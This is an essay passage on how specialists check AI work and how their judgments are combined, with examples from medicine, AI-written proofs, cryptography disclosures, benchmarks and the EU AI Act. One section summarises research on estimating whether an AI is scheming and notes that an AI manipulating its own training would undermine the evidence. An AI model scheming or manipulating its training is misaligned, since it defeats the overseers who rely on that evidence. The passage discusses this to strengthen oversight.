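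Yes-or-no verdicts also hide how confident each subgroup is. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on this branch of theory, covers only whether a group accepts or rejects a claim, not how likely its members think the claim is. Suppose the plan is safe only if the dose is right and the software applies it correctly. If each subgroup thinks its premise is 70% likely, both will vote "yes" and the hospital will approve the plan. But if the premises are independent, the chance that both are true is only 49%. The subgroups should instead report probabilities, which someone then has to combine.

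### When correct parts make an overconfident whole

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes combining probabilities as one of the main difficulties in plans to have AI agents research how to make more capable AI systems safe. Somebody would have to combine many research results into an estimate of whether the next system is *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and much of that argument applies to any large question that people divide into smaller ones.

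Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgment. For example, researchers may train a small AI to misbehave and then study it, but experts may disagree about how far the results apply to a different, more capable AI. Current methods for dividing up hard questions assume that one person can answer each part correctly.

The warfarin plan also raises such a question: how much should a trial in Changsha count for patients in another country, whose genes, diets and other medicines may differ? A pharmacologist and a statistician could agree on every number in the trial and still answer it differently. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing a question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say that nobody knows how often this is true in safety research.

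The router can sometimes leave such a disagreement unsettled by working out the conclusion twice, once with each specialist's answer. If the plan is acceptable either way, the disagreement doesn't matter. If it is acceptable under only one answer, the director should be told that the decision depends on a question the experts disagree on, because the director couldn't see this from a single averaged number.

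Even if every part of an answer is correct, the whole may be overconfident because the parts' uncertainties are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that an AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is strong, but it is much weaker if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the odds that the AI is safe start out even, and each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the AI is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. Each reassuring result then doubles the odds. Ten independent reassuring results raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1%.

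Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the AI is scheming. After ten reassuring papers, the odds against scheming are only about 10 to 1, which leaves about a 9% chance of scheming. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change that. Even if each paper reported its own uncertainty honestly, someone who multiplied the results together would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 90.

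Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of such correlations. AI agents may share training data and even weights (the numbers that training adjusts), human reviewers may share biases, and research projects may share methods and assumptions. Some of these links are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not.

Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal every link between them. For example, if you toss two fair coins, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, but together those two determine the third. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new AI learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relies on the assumption that it can't becomes unreliable at the same time.

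A reviewer could avoid much of this by relying on a few important papers. But if an AI chooses them, the reviewer has to trust its judgment of which papers are important. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from safety engineering, where people draw diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also suggest testing new methods in experiments such as sandwiching.

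A hospital can do a simple version of this. The reviewers of the warfarin plan probably all assume that the blood tests in the patient records are accurate. If the laboratory's equipment gave low readings for a year, the pharmacologist could be wrong about the dose and the statistician about the results, however carefully they worked. The router could ask each specialist to list their assumptions, and send any that appear on several lists to someone who can check them, in this case the laboratory scientist. This would still miss any assumption so familiar that nobody thought to list it.

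## Which questions should not be left to specialists?

Suppose the specialists have checked one another's assumptions and agree that the warfarin plan has a 15% chance of causing more serious bleeding than the old rule. The director still has to decide whether 15% is too high, and knowing more pharmacology, statistics or software engineering would not settle that.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting any scientific hypothesis involves a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so whoever accepts one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who tests a drug for a lethal ingredient should demand more certainty than someone who checks a batch of belt buckles. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

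### How likely must harm be before the hospital blocks the plan?

The hospital can make two mistakes. It can approve a harmful plan (a missed harm), or it can block a safe one (a false alarm) and deny patients a better dosing rule. If *p* is the probability that the plan is harmful, blocking it is the better choice when

p × cost of a missed harm > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should block the plan once harm is more than 10% likely, because at 10% the expected harm from approving equals that from blocking. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. When harm is 15% likely, a director who holds the first view blocks the plan and one who holds the second approves it, although they agree about the pharmacology.

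*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that a doctor who orders a prostate biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive cancer exceeds 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The right threshold varies between patients. One with school-age children may want a biopsy at a lower risk than one who dreads invasive procedures. Medical knowledge can rule out extreme thresholds, but it leaves a wide range to choose from. Vickers and colleagues think, for example, that nobody should demand a risk above 20% before accepting this biopsy.

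A threshold of 50% is also a choice, although it looks neutral. According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), this threshold makes sense when both mistakes are equally bad, and panels that write clinical guidelines generally choose other thresholds when one is worse. Measuring a judge by its share of right answers likewise treats all mistakes as equally bad. The threshold for sending a question from an AI to a person also sets how much each kind of mistake counts. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending an AI's result to an expert. At 5%, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30%, about 2.3 times as much.

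The pharmacologist can supply the 15% estimate and tell the director how often serious bleeds kill or disable people. But the pharmacologist has no special authority to judge how bad those outcomes are compared with the harm of keeping a worse dosing rule. The director may not need an exact ratio between the two harms. At a 15% chance of harm, blocking is right if a missed harm is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm (85 ÷ 15), so someone only has to decide whether it is.

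### Can specialists just report probabilities?

An obvious reply to Rudner is that scientists can report how likely a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defends this view with the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian to a pet monkey. The same probability of safety might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. Declaring the batch "safe" or "unsafe" would then serve one of them badly, but if the scientist reports the probability, each can use a suitable threshold.

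Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15%, and has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, though he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view.

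Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner or Jeffrey was right. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's defenders have not refuted Jeffrey, or Isaac Levi's objection that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but thinks scientific advisers have to make value judgments anyway, for practical reasons.

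The best case against Jeffrey's division of labor concerns the work done before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a 1978 study of whether dioxin, a pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers, and regulators relied heavily on the results. Another pathologist reviewed the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a team of seven reviewed them in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three examinations found different numbers of tumors. The seven disagreed on how to classify some slides, so they took a majority vote.

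A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to unnecessary regulation, while one who counts none makes it look safer, which may leave the public exposed. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally keep pathologists from weighing these consequences, but at the higher doses, liver damage visible on the slides revealed which rats had received it. The probability a regulator sees already reflects how the pathologist chose to count borderline growths.

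Interpreting the results also required choosing whether to assume that a safe dose exists. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, which could mean that small doses are harmless. But each group had only 50 rats, so even if the dose caused cancer in one extra rat in 100, a group had a 61% chance of having no extra cases (0.99⁵⁰). Countries that assumed a safe dose exists allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

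Douglas concludes that scientists should weigh the consequences of error when they make such choices. This doesn't mean that wanting a claim to be true counts as evidence for it, or that the scientists' own values should decide. A pathologist could instead report counts with and without the borderline cases, so the regulator can see how much difference they make. This wouldn't work for every small choice in a study, but it would for the few that could change the regulator's decision.

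Sometimes a specialist cannot give a credible probability. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) discusses methods for making decisions under these conditions, which economists call *ambiguity*. Suppose the pharmacologist will say only that the chance of harm is between 2% and 14%, and the hospital's threshold is 10%. A director who uses the midpoint, 8%, would approve the plan, but one who prepares for the worst case, 14%, would block it. How cautious the director should be is also a question outside the pharmacologist's expertise.

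### Are some people better at moral questions?

Even if pharmacologists have no special authority on how bad a bleed is, ethicists might. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) argues that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the best moral theory, and that experts need this knowledge to advise others. If so, training in ethics should help. But moral philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and different theories can lead to different advice about warfarin. Someone who cares only about the total amount of harm might accept two extra bleeds to prevent one stroke that does three times as much damage as each bleed. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it might refuse, because the treatment causes the bleeds.

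Disagreement doesn't prove that nobody judges better than anyone else, since the pathologists disagreed too. An ethicist may be good at noticing inconsistencies, such as a committee treating bleeds as worse than strokes last month and strokes as worse than bleeds today. Laypeople can recognize that kind of mistake once someone points it out, but they have no comparable way to check whether the ethicist weighs bleeds against strokes correctly. This is why morality is one of the domains Nguyen considers most likely to be a cognitive island.

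Even if people could identify a moral expert, it might be wrong to defer to one. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a puzzle from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. Nobody minds if Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia only because a geography expert told him. It seems stranger for him to become convinced that an action is wrong only because a moral expert said so. One explanation is that we expect people to understand the reasons for their moral views, so that they can apply those views to new cases and justify them to others. Hills notes in *Moral Testimony* that most philosophers still allow some people to defer, such as children and perhaps adults who have good reason to think their own judgment is biased. A director whose bonus depends on adopting the AI's plan might be one of those adults.

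In a hospital, the authority to decide matters at least as much as expertise. Patients suffer the bleeds and strokes, so they can reasonably object if somebody else decides how to trade one against the other, even if that person reasons better than they do. They have no such objection when a pharmacologist tells them how quickly the liver breaks down warfarin, because that doesn't depend on what anybody wants.

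### Choosing whose judgment counts

People who rate AI outputs often disagree without anyone having made a mistake. One rater may find a joke harmless and another find it insulting, even though both understand it. Dawid and Skene's method would treat a minority with different values as bad judges, because its members often disagree with the majority. A useful test is to give the raters the same facts and ask again. If they still disagree, more evidence probably won't help, and someone has to choose whose judgment counts.

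*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to make that choice openly. Developers usually train a program on the majority's label for each example, so the program learns the views of whichever group supplied the most raters. In jury learning, the developer instead chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury, such as six women and six men. The program predicts how individual raters with those characteristics would judge a new example and combines the predictions.

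Gordon and colleagues tested this on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 raters had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The program combines a language model, which reads the comment, with the kind of system that recommends films, which learns how people's tastes differ. It draws 100 juries that fit the developer's description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages. A score of 1 or more counts as toxic.

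The choice of jury can decide whether a comment counts as toxic. If the program predicts an average rating of 1.4 from women and 0.8 from men, a jury of six women and six men gives the comment 1.1, which counts as toxic, but a jury of three women and nine men gives it 0.95, which does not.

The jury learning program's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard program that makes one prediction for everybody. The standard program was worst for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65. A version given only each person's race, sex and politics had an average error of 0.81, so adding how that person had rated other comments made the predictions much more accurate. This is a reason not to treat one patient's judgment as representative of all patients.

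Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed 16 of those juries. The share of non-White people on them was 2.9 times their share among the original raters. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard program's on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones that raters found divisive. Some of those differences may have come from the better predictions instead of the new juries, because the comparison changed both at once.

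The members of a predicted jury never discuss the case, and they cannot object if the program mispredicts their views. The developer also chooses the jurors, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist program. They recommend publishing the composition of the jury so that others can challenge it.

### Patients, the public or ethicists?

AI companies have also asked members of the public to help write general rules for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The two organizations kept the principles that people with different opinions supported and trained a model on them. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. Their views mostly matched the company's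 published rules, and where they differed, OpenAI changed some of the rules.

Keeping only widely popular principles makes the rules easier to defend, but it leaves out the divisive questions, where a panel would be most useful. In both projects, the company also decided what to do with the answers.

A representative sample seems right for rules that affect nearly everyone, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics. It suits the warfarin plan less well. If one adult in 100 takes the drug, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten patients, and the other 990 people could easily outvote them on a risk they will never face themselves. Patients know more about living with that risk. But the patients who volunteer may be unusual, and a panel of patients has little reason to consider the burden on everyone else.

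Ethicists could help either kind of panel notice inconsistencies and neglected interests. The case for letting ethicists decide is that popular values can be bad. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, accepts that the ethically best values and the democratic ones can differ, and notes that we can't use decision theory to choose between them. A hospital has a practical reason to prefer the patients, because it can find out who takes warfarin much more easily than who is right about ethics. Where the plan allows it, the hospital could also let each patient choose between a higher and a lower INR target, so that the panel only has to set the default.

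### Splitting a mixed question

The question "Should the hospital adopt this plan?" mixes facts and values. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, call the general approach to such questions "separating truth from justice". The router could ask the specialists how many bleeds and strokes to expect, and ask a panel of patients how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed. Suppose the specialists expect six more serious bleeds and four fewer strokes per 1,000 patients. The plan is then worthwhile if a stroke is more than 1.5 times as bad as a bleed (6 ÷ 4), so the panel only has to decide whether it is.

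Winsberg doubts that values can be "packaged for transfer" like this. Suppose you ask an expert whether you have time to cross the road before a truck arrives. The answer depends on when the truck will arrive and how bad it would be for you to be hit, and the expert may be unable to say how much each contributed. Values also concern more specific outcomes than "a serious bleed", which could mean a blood transfusion or permanent brain damage. Winsberg therefore favors involving the people affected when scientists choose their methods.

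The hospital can meet part of this objection by asking about each kind of bleed separately and having the specialists report their borderline cases. Suppose there are six extra bleeds without the borderline cases and eight with them, so that a stroke has to be at least 1.5 times as bad as a bleed if they are left out and at least twice as bad if they are counted. If the panel thinks a stroke is three times as bad, the borderline cases don't matter. If it thinks 1.7 times, the outcome depends on whether they are counted, so the patients and specialists should go through them together.

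## Who chooses the specialists who check AI work today?

The hospital in the warfarin example chooses its own reviewers, so it can pick people who gain nothing from approving the plan. In practice, the company that built the AI often chooses the reviewers. Who chooses them matters less when others can repeat the review, which is easier for some kinds of AI work than others.

### A proof in physics

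On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had lacked such a proof, though they had used theories of this kind for decades to describe the forces between particles. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand its new results.

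Five physicists examined the Yang–Mills proof. Lausson (2026), in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*, reported that they included a Nobel laureate and the person who wrote the official statement of the problem, and that at first nobody else could read the proof.

OpenAI supplied its Yang-Mills proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A Lean file contains a formal statement of the theorem and a proof, and a computer checks that the proof establishes the statement. Without this check, a human referee would have had to follow every step of a 1,147-page written proof, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

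But the computer can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example involving Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

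This slip is fairly harmless, because Lean will reject any attempt to prove a false statement. A slip that makes the theorem easier to prove is worse. If the formal statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept an argument known since the 17th century, and a careless reader might think it proved the whole theorem.

The Yang–Mills committee found a problem of this second kind. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues describe comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The person who wrote the official problem statement was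 unusually well qualified to make that comparison.

The committee also had to judge who deserved credit, and concluded that OpenAI's material does not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean can show which results a proof uses, but not who first had the ideas behind them. The people who know a field's history well enough to judge this have often contributed to it themselves, or have friends who did. A committee can reduce the risk of bias by giving its reasons in enough detail for others to dispute them.

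### What outsiders can check

Once the committee released the Lean proof, anyone with the right skills could run it and read the formal statement. So in principle, OpenAI's choice of whom to approach doesn't matter much. If five friendly physicists had approved a weak theorem, a more critical one could have pointed out the weakness.

Checking AI work can take more computing power than a specialist has. When Anthropic asked the writer of the Xena post to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code was 13 million lines long and the writer's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The check was real, but it depended on equipment that belonged to the company under review.

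Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. Xena discusses another AI-written proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. The writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

A paper that comes with Lean code may still need a specialist, because the code may not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with code. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the middle of the paper. A router who assumed that results with Lean code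 need no specialist would be wrong about roughly one in eight of them (38 ÷ 290 ≈ 13%).

### Should the reviewers have kept the proof to themselves?

The committee's decision to withhold the material during its review was controversial. Douglas and colleagues argue that the review justified a short delay. Without the review, readers would have had to discover for themselves that the first theorem was too weak and the credit inadequate. But while only five people can read a proof, nobody else can check their judgment of it.

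The committee accepted part of this objection. It still favors a short, fixed delay, but thinks the group that applies such a policy should not also set it. It would like physicists to decide the policy in an open discussion, preferably organized by a professional society. Until then, it will not hold anything back. On November 25 it released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems.

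That seems the better arrangement, at least for mathematics. Readers can wait for the committee's verdict or, if they are able, judge for themselves.

The committee has also offered to review other people's work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, and several people have sent theirs in. It will review these submissions as time permits and may not get to them all. Its five members now decide whose work gets a verdict, which is worth having even though anyone may publish without their approval.

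Mathematicians have set up a body that depends less on any single company. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) describes nine unpaid mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who will advise any AI company that asks and plan to publish their recommendations. Their task is to advise on how companies should release results, rather than to check whether the results are right.

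### Two discoveries in cryptography

Within a few days in late 2026, the public learned of two sets of AI results about encryption. Outsiders could examine only one of them.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, saw the results before publication. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of the standards. The panel found that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against their lowest security levels, which makes it completely impractical. It also warned that researchers would probably find more efficient versions.

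The papers came with Lean proofs, but according to Anthropic, only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. The Yang–Mills committee used five specialists for the same job and found a mistake. However, because the papers are public, any cryptographer can repeat the AI models' comparison or recalculate the panel's estimate.

The second set of results is secret. On December 2, American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting encryption now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, to avoid helping attackers.

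Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use and posed no immediate threat. He would not identify the algorithms. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred the question to the National Security Agency (NSA).

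The companies chose to tell the government, and the American agency chose to tell the British agency. The public doesn't know which specialists examined the mathematics or exactly what anyone asked them.

### How much is a secret confirmation worth?

Suppose you half believe the NSA. The NCSC's agreement should raise your confidence if its own mathematicians worked through the discovery, but it adds little if the NCSC simply trusted the NSA's analysis, like the experts in Goldman's example who copy each other. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that somebody in Britain checked, but an outsider can't be sure.

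Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is also some evidence, though it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same one.

Outside experts are not much help here. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, listed three possible explanations:

- a faster way to break current encryption with an ordinary computer;
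- a faster way to break it with a quantum computer;
- a better way to correct errors in quantum computers, so that a smaller one would be enough.

The first would be fairly serious if the method were efficient enough to use. Postlethwaite said that nothing public made any of the three more likely than the others. The companies later said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, which seems to count against the third. Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton, quoted on the same page, said the current understanding was that AI had found theoretical weaknesses with no practical use at present. Both know far more cryptography than the average reader, but without the evidence they can judge this question little better than a layperson could.

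People who have seen the evidence may not be free to discuss it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that they are sworn to secrecy and that anyone who speaks out risks losing access to information about the biggest event of their career. If that is right, their silence doesn't show that they agree with the official account. Soghoian adds that the most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

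The public can still look at what the people with the evidence do. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to the new encryption standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. The move takes money and effort, so they probably believe what they say. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that both companies were also among eight technology companies that backed the NSA's call to switch. The other companies' support is weak confirmation unless they had seen the evidence too.

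People don't need to know the details to decide whether to switch. Postlethwaite points out that all three explanations are consistent with moving to the new standards, which organizations were supposed to do anyway. The evidence about these standards is also much more public than it was for the old ones. Someone who suspects the NSA of steering people towards encryption it can break can at least read Anthropic's lattice papers and the panel's assessment.

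The secrecy matters more for deciding how quickly to switch. *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to encryption. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat" that day. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the switch immediately, while the NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

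These positions can all be reasonable, because a military network loses more from a broken code than a shop does. But a hospital has to guess whether it can wait until 2030 to protect its patients' records. A government could reduce the guesswork by showing the evidence to a panel like the one that assessed the lattice papers, and letting the panel publish a verdict on how urgent the problem is without revealing the method.

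### Physicians who write the marking scheme

OpenAI also recruited the physicians who wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer questions about health (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The 262 physicians had practiced in 60 countries and represented 26 specialties. They wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, listing what a good answer to each should do, such as tell the user to call an ambulance, and what mistakes it should avoid. An AI model, GPT-4.1, then grades each answer against these criteria.

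Here, unlike in most of the arrangements discussed so far, physicians decide in advance what matters, and a machine applies their decisions to any number of answers. An afternoon of a physician's work, including any mistakes, can therefore affect thousands of later tests.

Arora and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a judge by having physicians decide whether answers met 34 criteria that a group of physicians had agreed were important. They then measured how well each judge's verdicts matched those of the other physicians. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician on five of the test's seven themes. This could mean that GPT-4.1 is an excellent judge, but a machine can also reach that standard if the physicians often disagree with each other.

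*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined where physicians disagreed when judging AI answers. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation, and no medical specialty stood out. About 82% of the variation depended on the particular case in ways the available labels could not explain. Physicians mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or bad and split over borderline ones. Missing information or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement.

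If this is right, a hospital might gain more by giving its reviewers the full patient history than by searching for slightly better reviewers. But the finding concerns fairly general criteria. Checking whether the AI asked for the information it needed takes less specialist knowledge than judging whether a warfarin dose is safe for patients with a rare gene.

A later version, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), relies more on matching. It covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot at work, and at least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each. OpenAI also had physicians in the relevant specialty write their own answers, with web access and unlimited time. Its best system scored higher than they did.

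OpenAI built that system, chose the tasks and recruited the physicians, but it published the conversations and criteria. A doctor can therefore look for criteria that reward a chatbot's habits, such as covering every possibility, more than good medical advice. Checking who judged what is harder. The original HealthBench's data on agreement identify physicians only by anonymous codes, so a reader can see that two of them disagreed but not whether either was a cardiologist.

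### An exam with wrong answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) recruited more openly. Its organizers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, invited experts anywhere to submit very hard questions and offered $500,000 in prizes. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to the final set of 2,500 questions.

The organizers first tested each question on leading AI models and kept it only if the models failed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees in relevant fields then assessed these questions and helped contributors improve them. But the instructions did not require them to verify a question's full explanation if this would take more than five minutes.

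Five minutes is very little time to review a question meant to defeat the best AI models, and the first step had made careful review more necessary. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. Removing the questions they answer correctly leaves 190 sound ones. All 50 faulty questions probably remain too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions would rise from 5% to about 21% (50 ÷ 240) before any reviewer sees them.

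FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions in 2025. Its AI system searched the literature for evidence about each answer, and human experts then evaluated a sample of 150. They found that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers and supported 51%. Another 19% depended on assumptions or on how one read the question.

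One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of this element, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and it is probably not a gas. FutureHouse thought the demand for questions AI could not answer had encouraged trick questions like this.

The exam's organizers responded by commissioning their own reviews. Their experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and with about 15% across the exam's public questions. The organizers also announced a version they would keep revising.

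Chance could shift FutureHouse's figure by about seven points either way in a sample of 150, too little to explain the gap between 29% and 18%. The two groups probably applied different standards to doubtful answers. FutureHouse also had a reason to reject more answers, since it was showing what its AI system could do. The organizers had a reason to reject fewer, since they wanted a sound exam, but their own experts still rejected more than one in six.

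The questions and answers are public, so a chemist who trusts neither group can look up oganesson, though an outside group had to start this process. The original reviewers were specialists with relevant degrees, but the organizers had asked them for less than a full check. If the answers stay wrong, an AI that answers every question correctly will lose points, as nearly happened with the physicists' answer key described earlier.

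### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some organizations to choose competent overseers. Its human oversight rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess who qualifies for credit or form part of certain medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26(2) requires the *deployer* (the organization that uses the system) to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

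The deployer, not the developer, therefore chooses the overseers. This keeps developers from choosing who checks their own systems, but deployers have a conflict of interest too. A company that bought an AI system to cut staff costs has a reason to appoint few overseers and give each of them a lot to approve.

These requirements do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Software that suggests warfarin doses would probably belong to the second group.

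The Act does not define "competence" or require any particular degree, license or test. One of its recitals (explanatory notes that help courts interpret the law) mentions "an adequate level of AI literacy". The Act defines AI literacy in terms of understanding AI systems, their opportunities and their risks. A hospital administrator could gain that understanding in a short course without learning any pharmacology.

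Such a course would probably not be enough, because Article 14 also calls for overseers who can interpret outputs and disregard them. Someone overseeing a dosing recommendation probably couldn't do this without knowing about the drug. But the Act lets deployers organize their own staff, and does not specify what should happen when an output raises questions in several fields. A hospital might appoint a pharmacologist, who can judge the dose but not the software. It might instead appoint a team, which seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but then someone has to divide the questions among its members.

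A specialist who checks AI work needs authority as well as expertise. A junior pharmacist may know that a dose is wrong but be unable to stop the system because only the head of department can do that, and the head may not have time to check.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as those that unlock a phone.

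How much the second person helps depends on how "separately" is applied. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false matches get through. If the second person sees the first one's decision and always goes along with it, 10% still do. A recital suggests that recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Such a log can show that two people pressed a button at different times, but not whether the second made up their own mind.

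The two-person rule also has an exception for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities when the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could matter a great deal because these authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

Outsiders will have trouble checking whether deployers choose well. Public bodies and some companies will have to describe their oversight arrangements to a regulator before they use certain high-risk systems, but the Act doesn't require a hospital to tell patients who oversees its software or what qualifications those people have. Regulators and courts will eventually have to decide what counts as competent, and the first case may well come after something has gone wrong. They will then need their own specialists to tell them whether a competent overseer would have noticed the problem.

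## How can laypeople check the assignment itself?

Suppose ten pharmacologists are qualified to judge the warfarin plan's dosing rule, and seven of them would call it safe. If the router picks one at random, the rule has a 70% chance of passing. A router who knows the ten well can guarantee either result by choosing the right reviewer, without pressuring that reviewer to give anything but an honest opinion.

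The director doesn't know which of the ten are right, and so can't tell whether the router chose well. Hiring someone to check the router doesn't solve this, because the director then needs to know whether that person is competent and honest. Hiring a second person to check the first raises the same question, a problem called the *regress of checkers*.

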